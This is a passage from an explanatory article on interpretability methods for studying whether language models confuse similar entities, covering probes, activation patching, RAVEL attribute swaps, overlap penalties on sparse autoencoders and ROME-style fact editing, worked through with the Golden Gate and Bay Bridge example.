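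Confusing two bridges is a slightly different problem from either of these, because the bridges are similar entities with different names. The score for the whole dataset includes such pairs, and was between 0.85 and 0.91 for the five models. But the overall score could be high even if a few pairs were badly mixed, and it can't detect confusion with an entity that is missing from the data. If no sentence mentioned the Bay Bridge, the Golden Gate Bridge could score perfectly even if the model confused the two.

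### Why random vectors look well separated

Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions before calculating these scores, because the measure becomes misleading in larger spaces:

| Dimensions | F1, random vectors | F1, Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the full size of this model's activations, random vectors with no information about any entity score higher than the model.

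This happens because each mention contributes to its own centroid. Suppose each entity has 20 mentions, all random vectors. A mention's squared distance to its own centroid averages 5% less than the mention's squared length, and its squared distance to any other centroid averages 5% more. This 10% gap is the same in any number of dimensions, but the random variation around it shrinks as dimensions are added. In 20 dimensions the typical variation is about 14%, enough to hide the gap, especially with thousands of other centroids. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 1%, so almost every mention ends up in the right cluster.

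One remedy is to leave each mention out of the centroid when measuring its distance. Random vectors would then be no closer to their own entity's centroid than to any other. Using fewer dimensions also works, but the choice of dimensions matters. Sakata and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that separate the entities best. They generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, without choosing directions to separate them. The score therefore shows how well the entities separate along directions chosen for that purpose, and the two bridges may be much closer in the full activation. A researcher could test two bridges fairly by finding the directions with one set of sentences and measuring separation with another.

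### The link to what the model writes

Separation matters for entity confusion only if it affects the output. Sakata and colleagues looked for such an effect in two ways.

They first compared 20 organisations that each go by similar names with 20 that each go by very different names. They had Llama-2 7B complete sentences about where each organisation has its headquarters or when it was founded, using its different names. The model gave its most common answer for an organisation 71% of the time in the group with similar names, but only 39% in the group with varied names. The researchers see this as support for the idea that mixed representations cause inconsistent answers. But they grouped the organisations by name variation rather than measured separation, and the more unusual names may simply be rare in the model's training data.

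Some of the inconsistent answers were close together. For example, the model dated the founding of "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and that of "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845. A model can therefore give a slightly wrong year without taking it from a related entity. An answer of 1936 for the Golden Gate Bridge could be the same kind of error.

The other experiment is more direct, although it alters the model's activations. The researchers gave Llama-2 13B the question "Does X refer to A or B?" and replaced the activation at X with one from a real mention of an entity. A and B were the correct entity and the entity closest to that mention's activation, for example San Diego and San Francisco. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was somewhat more accurate on entities with better separation, but the correlation was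 only 0.18, so separation accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Separation measured this way is therefore a weak guide to which entities the model will mix up.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Researchers can also measure separation with a probe. Sakata and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the entity from the 20-dimensional activation, and it reached an F1 of about 0.9 in early layers. However, a probe can succeed without detecting what its designer intended. For example, a probe trained to distinguish sentences about the two bridges could succeed by detecting whether the word before "Bridge" was "Gate" or "Bay". That result would show that the model retains information about the previous word, not that it links each name to different facts. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe for grammatical categories may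 instead be detecting particular words.

One check is to test the probe on sentences that describe a bridge without naming it, for example as "the suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin County". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise in activations that lack the information. Researchers therefore also use control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence that the model represents the information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, treats such controls as standard and recommends following them with causal tests.

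Causal tests are necessary because a model may hold information it never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this point to amnesic probing, a method Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information a probe had identified and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the model needed the information.

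A probe can recover information that a model doesn't use, or miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activation that represent the objects, but swapping those parts with ones from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks or ignores a distinction.

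*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case closer to entity confusion, in which a language model chose the wrong candidate. The researchers collected trials with this error, then trained a linear probe on the model's final layer to predict the right candidate. In one setting the probe was correct on 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance. If a probe could similarly recover the correct date, 1937, when a model answers 1936, the model would still represent that date, and researchers could look for the cause of the error in how the model selects its answer.

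### Similar names from the Mongol world

Tests of a model's answers measure its behavior directly, so they don't need to establish separately whether the model uses the information that distinguishes two entities. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can decide if two mentions in historical sources on the Mongol world refer to the same person. In these sources, one person may appear under many spellings in several scripts, and different people may share a name. For example, two women are called Oghul Qaimish, but their dates, relatives and political setting differ.

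The main test contained 316 pairs of names. For 108 of these, the researchers also prepared short descriptions based on the sources, with details such as office, family and dates. A model could answer that the two names referred to the same person, that they referred to different people, or that the evidence was ambiguous.

Seven of the 108 pairs had misleadingly similar names. Given only the names, all five models scored 0 out of 7. Given the descriptions too, four models got all seven right, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, got six right and answered "ambiguous" once. On five pairs of different people with identical names, adding the descriptions raised the models' combined score from 0 to 24 out of 25.

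The scores of zero overstate how often the models confused different people, because Chen and Zhang counted "ambiguous" as wrong. Three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash) never gave a wrong "same" or "different" answer on any of the 316 pairs of names, so they must have answered "ambiguous" for all seven misleading pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra gave only four such wrong answers in the whole test, so it must have answered "ambiguous" for at least three of the seven. That is a sensible answer when two names are identical and there is no other information. Only Qwen3-8B, a small open model that always chose "same" or "different", answered "same" for all seven.

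Qwen's other errors are better evidence of confusion. It was right on 94.4% of the 108 pairs when given only the descriptions, without names. When Chen and Zhang put the names back, its accuracy fell to 88.0%. This drop could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but all 13 errors Qwen made with the names present merged two different people. In ten of these pairs, it had told the people apart without the names, so the descriptions contained enough information to separate them.

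This suggests testing a model on landmarks both with and without their names. A researcher could describe the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, ask for the opening year, then add the name and see whether the model answers 1936 more or less often. However, the benchmark tests whether two mentions match, not whether a model attaches the right fact to an entity. Chen and Zhang had not released the data when they published the paper, so other researchers could not yet check the individual pairs.

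### What "conflation" means in another benchmark

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes conflation among its error types, but uses the word to mean merging separate entities from a text into an event that never happened, rather than giving one entity another's fact. In its example, the text says that a film starred Leonardo DiCaprio and that Brad Pitt won an award that year. The model writes about an award-winning film starring both.

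The researchers mainly study models that correct a text when they should only summarise or rephrase it. They replaced names in Wikipedia texts with similar but wrong ones, then checked whether the original name reappeared in the output. In summaries of texts altered by a method based on word similarity, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.35% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 2.81%.

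The conflation scores come only from outputs that contained both names, and these were less than 3% of cases in most of the summary settings. GPT-4.1 rated a sample of these outputs from 0 to 5 for each type of error. With the same method of alteration, GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.35 for conflation, which is GPT-4.1's rating of how strong the pattern was, not an error rate. Li and colleagues also describe "homonym confusion", such as a summary mixing up George Washington and the city. This is closer to entity confusion, though the two San Francisco bridges don't share a name.

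The study suggests that a test of what a model remembers should not include false facts in the prompt. If the prompt gives a false date for a bridge, a model that answers with the true date may be correcting the prompt rather than confusing two bridges.

### A step-by-step test for landmarks

These studies suggest a test specifically for landmarks. It works on any model that answers questions, except for one step that requires access to the model's logits.

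1. **Choose the landmarks.** Pick 20 pairs of the same type in the same city, such as the two San Francisco bridges, and one fact that differs within each pair. Add an unrelated landmark of the same type to each pair as a control. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a good control would be a similarly famous bridge in another region that also opened in 1937, since 1936 would then be an equally near miss for both.
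2. **Check each fact in isolation.** Ask a plain question about each landmark in a fresh conversation, several times, and replace any set in which the model gets a fact wrong. This serves the same purpose as the probe questions that Hu and colleagues used.
3. **Ask matched questions in ten wordings.** Use the same wordings for the landmark and its control, changing only the name and the place. Include unfinished sentences, polite requests and longer passages about the city.
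4. **Record the answers and the logit difference.** Count how often the model gives the neighbour's fact, and note how far the right answer's logit is above the neighbour's.
5. **Compare with the control.** Count how often the model gives the same wrong answer for the unrelated landmark. In the running example, this is how often it dates the control bridge to 1936.

Step 3 has to use wordings other than the plain question in step 2, because the check in step 2 will already have removed most of the facts that the model gets wrong when asked plainly. *HACK* (2025), a study of errors on facts that models know, used prompts such as a request for help with a tricky question and a story about two students preparing for a test. Rewording the prompts produced similar patterns of error in Mistral, which suggests that such results need not depend on one phrase.

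No single check is perfect. A model that gets a fact wrong 9% of the time has a 57% chance of answering correctly six times in a row. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) offers a finer measure for cases where probabilities are available. For one of its datasets, the researchers took the difference m between the log-likelihoods of the right and wrong answers, without any supporting text, and converted it into a probability with the sigmoid σ(m). If the right answer is three times as likely as the wrong one, the result is 0.75. They attributed a repeated error to the supporting text only when this probability was high, and they did not treat a repeated error by itself as evidence that the model had learned something false.

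Logits reveal a weakness before it causes wrong answers. In the earlier example with made-up logits, 1937 led 1936 by 0.8 for the Golden Gate Bridge, which gave it a probability of 69%. If the correct year for the control leads by 2.3, its probability is 91%. A model that always chose the most likely year would get both right, so counting correct answers would miss the difference.

*The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) notes that when several entities begin with the same letters, researchers cannot always tell which one a token stands for. Years that share a first token have the same problem. If a model splits 1937 and 1936 into "193" and a last digit, the researcher has to add "193" to the prompt and compare the logits of "7" and "6".

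### Working the numbers

Twenty pairs and ten wordings give 200 questions about the landmarks and 200 about the controls. Suppose the model gives the neighbour's fact 18 times for the landmarks and 3 times for the controls. These numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| | Questions | Neighbour's fact | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |
| Unrelated controls | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
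| Excess | | | 7.5 percentage points |

The excess of 7.5 points estimates the share of answers that depend on the link between the two landmarks. Without the control, the researcher would report 9%, which includes a general tendency to give that answer. If the 400 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from about 3 to 12 points.

The answers would not be fully independent, because the ten questions about each pair concern the same fact. Eighteen errors spread over 15 pairs would suggest a general tendency to confuse similar landmarks. If all 18 came from the 20 questions about two pairs, the model would be confusing those two pairs and perhaps no others. The researcher should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole pairs. Chen and Zhang took a similar precaution because 31 of the people in their 108 pairs appeared more than once.

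It also helps to count wrong years that are equally close to the correct one but belong to neither bridge. If the model dates the Golden Gate Bridge to 1938 about as often as to 1936, it is probably just imprecise about the year. Asking about the Bay Bridge too would show whether the model also gives it the Golden Gate Bridge's year, and so whether unequal storage is a likely cause.

### Causes the test cannot tell apart

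An excess of 7.5 points would make ignorance, a general preference for certain answers and ordinary imprecision less likely explanations. Several others would remain:

- The features or keys for the two landmarks overlap, whether because the model is short of space or because the landmarks share properties.
- The model stores too little that distinguishes the landmarks.
- The model retrieves both facts, and its attention heads select the wrong one.
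- The training text links the landmark directly with its neighbour's fact. An article might say that the Bay Bridge opened in 1936, six months before the Golden Gate Bridge, which puts 1936 close to both names.

Of these causes, only a shortage of space requires superposition, and its errors would have the same form as the rest.

Combining the test with a measure of separation would narrow the possibilities a little. If overlap contributes to the errors, the pairs with the poorest separation should have the largest excess. Twenty pairs would probably be too few to show this. If the correlation were as weak as the 0.18 Sakata and colleagues found, a researcher would need about 240 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a clear correlation would leave the cause uncertain, as it did with the angles Lu and colleagues measured.

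## Changing one entity and checking its neighbours

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses its representations of two landmarks separately, a question that angles and error counts leave open. If the model keeps the Golden Gate Bridge and the Bay Bridge apart when it computes an answer, altering what it stores about one should not change its answers about the other. Researchers can replace activations during a single run, which has no effect on later prompts, or change the weights, which affects every later question, including those about neighbouring entities.

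### Patching one bridge into the other's prompt

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used is a version of it. For the two bridges, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on "The Bay Bridge opened in the year" and save the residual stream at "Bridge", the last token of the name, after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in the year" and record how far the logit of 1937 is above that of 1936.
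3. Run the Golden Gate prompt again, but replace the vector at "Bridge" with the saved one, after the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the new difference.
5. Repeat this for every layer, then with the two prompts reversed.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1937 leads by 0.8 in the normal Golden Gate run and trails by 2.0 in the Bay Bridge run. If it trails by 1.3 after the patch, the patch has moved the difference by 2.1 out of a possible 2.8, or 75%.

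| Answer after the patch | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 1936 | The activation at this token and layer carries enough to determine the year |
| 1937, with its lead unchanged | The model gets the year from somewhere else, such as another token |
| 1937, with a smaller lead | This activation carries part of the information |
| An unrelated year or word | The patch has disrupted the run |

The effect should be largest in the layers after attention has brought the rest of the name to "Bridge" and before it has moved the year to the end of the prompt.

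None of these results would show that the model represents the bridges separately, because the patch replaces everything in the activation, not just the opening year. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, for example, Muratore and Mathis (2026) wanted to transfer the position of the right option from one multiple-choice question to another. When the first question labelled its options with letters and the second used digits, copying the whole activation made the model answer with the first question's letter in 44% of cases, although that letter was not an option in the second question.

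A more precise test swaps only part of the activation. The researcher picks a subspace, which is a small set of directions, and computes

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where h_base and h_source are the activations from the two prompts and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. If the subspace carries the opening year and nothing else, the model should now give 1936 for the Golden Gate Bridge but still place its northern end in Marin County.

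Overlap would interfere with this. Suppose that a model reads the year along (1, 0) and the location along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The Golden Gate activation is (1, 2) and the Bay Bridge activation is (3, 5). Replacing the Golden Gate activation's year component with the Bay Bridge's gives (3, 2). This changes the location reading from 2.2 to 3.4, a third of the way to the Bay Bridge's 5.8, even though the swap was meant to change only the year. If later layers read the location along (0, 1) instead, the swap leaves it unchanged.

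### Changing one attribute of a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of swap into a benchmark, *RAVEL*. Its entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities is listed with its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers generally kept only the facts that the model under study already got right.

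To test whether part of an activation represents the continent, they take that part from a run on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and insert it into prompts about Paris. After "Paris is in the continent of", the model should now answer "Asia". After "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". Two scores measure this:

- The cause score is how often the chosen attribute changes to that of the other entity.
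- The isolation score is how often the remaining attributes stay as they were.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. If a swap changes the continent 80% of the time and leaves the other attributes unchanged 60% of the time, it scores 70%. A swap that did nothing would score 50%, with 0% for cause and 100% for isolation. A swap that replaced every attribute perfectly would also score 50%, so only the margin above 50% is evidence of separation.

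Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing what to swap in Llama-2 7B, always at the last token of the name. They tested each on entities and on prompt wordings that it had not been trained on, and took the best layer:

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Some of the directions along which activations vary most | 39.5% | 39.1% |
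| SAE | Latents that help a classifier identify the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| RLAP | The subspace that a probe needs to read the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DBM | Individual numbers in the activation, chosen by trying swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| MDBM | As DBM, but also trained to leave other attributes alone | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | A subspace found by trying swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | As DAS, but also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

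The SAE scored slightly lower than no intervention would. This may be partly because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so inserting its output changes more than the chosen latents. The best method, MDAS (multi-task distributed alignment search), could score well using a subspace of only 4% of the dimensions.

Without the extra training for isolation, swapping the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. MDAS largely fixed this, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from any one method.

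This is better evidence of structural overlap than of a shortage of space. A city's country is a good guide to its language, so a model may derive one from the other. Sometimes changing a second attribute is even the consistent response. For example, a model that comes to treat Paris as a Japanese city should also place it in Asia, but the isolation score counts this as a failure.

Separation also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, MDAS could change the answer fairly often from layer 8 onward, but isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Testing only one early layer could therefore make a model look more confused than it is when it answers.

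RAVEL checks the other attributes of the same entity, but not the same attribute of neighbouring entities. A high score would show that a model stores the Golden Gate Bridge's opening year separately from its location, but not separately from the Bay Bridge's opening year. A swap during one run cannot test whether the two years are stored separately, because the prompt is about only one bridge.

### Newer results on RAVEL

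*MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, uses the part of RAVEL about the country, continent and language of cities. *MIB* (2025) reports that methods can generally locate and separate these attributes, while swapping the whole activation fails. In its version, half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another. Muratore and Mathis compared the published results with those of their own method, which learns a subspace from the model's own answers and needs no list of correct ones. These are the accuracies at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B:

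| What is swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| The whole activation | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| Selected SAE latents | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| Subspace of Muratore and Mathis | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| DAS subspace | 85% | 67% | 70% |

DAS scores 23 points higher than a random subspace for continent, but only 15 or 16 points higher for country and language. Because a random choice of directions gets 55%, an accuracy of 70% shows less separation than it seems to.

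A method with a low average success rate can still work well on some groups of inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used MDAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out data, swapping this subspace between cities gave the expected result only 14.3% of the time. They then tested cities in pairs and linked two cities only if swapping worked in both directions. About 10% of pairs passed, and most of these were pairs of cities that share a language. Swaps worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones.

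That 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping the language of London with that of Chicago should leave both answers at "English". A subspace that carried almost no information about language would therefore also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS achieved isolation partly by collapsing the attribute it was meant to isolate. A test on landmarks needs pairs whose answers differ, because otherwise a swap that does nothing will pass.

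Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have not clearly improved results on this task. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts RAVEL by learning which latents to transfer from one city to another, for example to change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an isolation score of 0.65 for its SAE design, higher than for the designs it was compared with. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method that reduces feature splitting and absorption, but the resulting SAE performed about the same on RAVEL as an ordinary one.

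### Making features more nearly perpendicular

Lu and colleagues measured the angles between concepts but did not change them, which left the direction of cause uncertain. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did change the angles. They began with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on overlap:

reconstruction error + λ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

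The sum runs over pairs of decoder directions, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. To save computation, each training step applied the penalty to a random sample of 1,024 latents. The researchers then froze the directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model and fine-tuned the rest of the model on maths problems. Everything in the residual stream had to pass through the autoencoder.

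The directions could not all become perpendicular to one another, because there were 65,536 of them in only 2,304 dimensions. For directions of length 1, the lower bound on total overlap implies a typical cosine similarity of at least 0.02.

Their reason for expecting cleaner interventions is a limit on the unwanted change in the output. When a researcher strengthens feature j by δ, one part of that limit is proportional to

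δ² Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose ten neighbours each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the feature. A push of 10 then gives 100 × 10 × 0.09 = 90. If training reduces the similarities to 0.1, the result is 10, a ninth as much. The argument assumes that the model reads each feature along the feature's own direction. Costa and Tolooshams found that an encoder can avoid some of this interference by reading along a different one, so the limit may overstate the problem.

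For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that each represented a male first name. They took 30 maths word problems about a man or boy, put each of the 12 names into each problem, and swapped that name's latent for each of the other 11, which gave 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model's solution would use the new name and otherwise stay the same.

| Result after the swap | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
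|---|---|---|
| New first name appears | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Share of the original solution kept, in order | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| New animal appears, in a similar test | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Right answer in the animal test | 62.8% | 72.5% |

The clearest gain is in the first row. The share of the original solution that survived hardly changed, and it was lower with the two weaker penalties (0.746 and 0.730) than with none. So the evidence that the intended change succeeds more often is stronger than the evidence that side effects become rarer. In one example from the most strongly penalised model, the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for words beginning with "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624.

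None of the penalties significantly reduced accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems, but the most strongly penalised model used only about two thirds as many latents as the unpenalised one. The tests covered only maths, so they do not show whether the model lost factual knowledge, which would matter more for landmarks. Training took about 24 hours on four large GPUs. In Llama 3.2 1B, a stronger penalty again made the new name appear more often, although the old name did not always disappear.

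These results support a causal link between overlap and failed interventions, with some reservations. The penalty also changed how many latents the model used, which could account for part of the gain. Fine-tuning altered the model, so the result does not describe how the original Gemma works. Changing a first name also does not affect the arithmetic. A comparable test for landmarks would be to ask the fine-tuned models for facts about similar bridges, with no intervention, and check whether the penalty reduced mix-ups.

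### Editing a fact and asking about its neighbours

A change to a model's weights lasts, so a researcher can edit what the model stores about one landmark and then ask it about another. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng and colleagues, makes such a change by inserting a new key and value into an MLP. In a well-known example, the edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the edit affects only the Eiffel Tower, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

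Meng and colleagues included this check in CounterFact, their 2022 test set, as "neighbourhood" questions about related subjects whose answers the edit should not change. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made the check stricter by placing the edited statement before the neighbour's question. For example, the model reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome just before it has to say where the Louvre is. This can expose spillover that the question alone misses, but the statement also affects the answer as ordinary context, so the unedited model has to answer the same prompts for comparison.

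For the two bridges, a researcher could edit the Golden Gate Bridge's opening year to 1950, then ask about the Bay Bridge and about an unrelated bridge in another country:

| Bay Bridge | Unrelated bridge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still 1936 | Unchanged | The edit is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge |
| 1950 | Unchanged | The edit spills over to similar entities |
| 1950 | 1950 | The edit has attached to something general, such as the word "Bridge" |
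| Some other year | Some other year | The edit has damaged recall in general |

Only the second row is specific evidence that the model fails to distinguish the two San Francisco bridges. A researcher who didn't also test the unrelated bridge could mistake the result in the third row for such evidence.

### How an edit reaches other facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated how much an edit should spill over. They started from the associative memory described earlier, in which a matrix returns a value for each key. After a series of edits, the value returned for another fact j changes by

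Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

where kᵢ is the key of the i-th edited fact, kⱼ is the key of fact j, and δᵢ is the difference between the new value and the one the matrix returned before the edit. The coefficient p determines how much of each edit reaches the other fact:

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, with C = KKᵀ

K contains all the keys as columns. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share, so p differs from cosine similarity. The edit leaves the other fact unchanged when p is 0 and applies to it in full when p is 1.

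Suppose an edit adds 10 to the logit of 1950 for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a fraction p of that increase carries over to the Bay Bridge. For the Bay Bridge, the logit of 1936 is normally 5 higher than the logit of 1950. If p is 0.3, the edit adds 3 to the logit of 1950 for the Bay Bridge, and the model still answers 1936. If p is 0.6, the edit adds 6 and the model answers 1950.

The formula also shows that changing one fact affects others when there are too few dimensions for the keys. With only the two bridge keys, p is exactly 0 because C⁻¹ corrects for their overlap, as described earlier. With three keys in two dimensions, C⁻¹ cannot fully correct for the overlap. If the keys have length 1 and lie 120° apart, p is −0.5 for every pair, so adding 10 to one fact subtracts 5 from each of the others.

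Hu and colleagues measured the overlap, p, between pairs of 128 facts from CounterFact in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. p was close to zero for most pairs but high for a few, and every layer of every model had some overlap. Within a family, larger models generally had values more concentrated around zero, as one would expect if more dimensions let a model separate more facts.

The pairs with the highest values are weaker evidence of superposition. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and it reached 1.00 in GPT-J. The researchers report that editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in GPT-J also changed Bukovsky's to French. They attribute this to the close relation between the two men. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J, although different companies make them.

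The two names in each pair end in the same characters. If the key comes from the last token of the name, and the first layer has added little information from the earlier tokens, the two keys could be nearly identical for that reason alone. This explanation is an inference, but it matters for the bridges, whose names both end in "Bridge", because an edit in the first layer could affect both even if the model represents them quite differently ten layers later.

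Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Methods such as ROME can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. The formula shows how small amounts of spillover could build up, but it does not distinguish incidental from structural overlap.

### Overlap that the intervention creates

The main objection to all these experiments is that an intervention may produce an effect that never occurs when the model runs normally. An edit adds a new term to the weights, and strong steering can move an activation far outside its usual range. If an edit to the Golden Gate Bridge also changes the year the model gives for the Bay Bridge, the edit affected both, but the unedited model might never have confused them. The same objection applies to the Golden Gate steering experiment.

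Huang and colleagues answer part of this objection by taking every swapped value from a real second prompt, because most values a researcher could insert would never arise from any input. This keeps the swapped part realistic, but not necessarily the combination. For example, a vector with the Bay Bridge's year and the Golden Gate Bridge's location may not arise from any text. A subspace can also change the output through a pathway unrelated to the feature it is named after, a problem for which Muratore and Mathis cite earlier work by Makelov and colleagues.

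Swapping activations along a random subspace of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the activation. The researcher should also record the score with no intervention. In one name-completion task, Muratore and Mathis found that this baseline scored 100% for one of the two variables, so high accuracy there was no evidence that a method had found the variable.

The strength of the push needs a similar check. Miller and colleagues tried strengths from 10 to 500 and chose 200, partly because lower ones did not reliably remove the old name. For landmarks, the researcher could first record how strongly the Bay Bridge feature responds to ordinary text, then keep every push within that range. If the neighbour's answer changes only at ten times the normal strength, the overlap probably has little effect in ordinary use.

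It also helps to look at the whole output, not just the two answers being compared. In a test on addition, Muratore and Mathis steered a model toward one of two candidate sums. With one version of their method, the requested sum was more probable than the other 93.2% of the time, but the two sums had a combined probability of only about 0.29. When the model could write any answer, it gave the requested one 63.7% of the time. A researcher who compared only the logits of 1937 and 1936 could likewise miss a third year that now has a higher logit than both.

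These controls make a forced change more believable, but starting with an error that the model makes by itself answers the objection better. A researcher could collect prompts that mention only the Golden Gate Bridge and lead the model to answer 1936, even though it answers 1937 when asked plainly. Replacing the activation at "Bridge" with the one from the plain question would show whether the error is already present there. If the answer returns to 1937, the researcher could restore the original activation and remove only its Bay Bridge component, at whatever strength it naturally has.

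Suppose removing the Bay Bridge component corrects 60 of 100 errors, while removing a random component of the same size corrects 15. That would be good evidence that a Bay Bridge signal contributes to the mistake when the model runs normally. The prompts must not mention the Bay Bridge, since that would give the model an ordinary reason to represent it. Even then, the signal might not come from overlapping directions. If the training text often discussed the two bridges together, the model may have learned to activate the Bay Bridge feature whenever the Golden Gate appears, because the association is useful.
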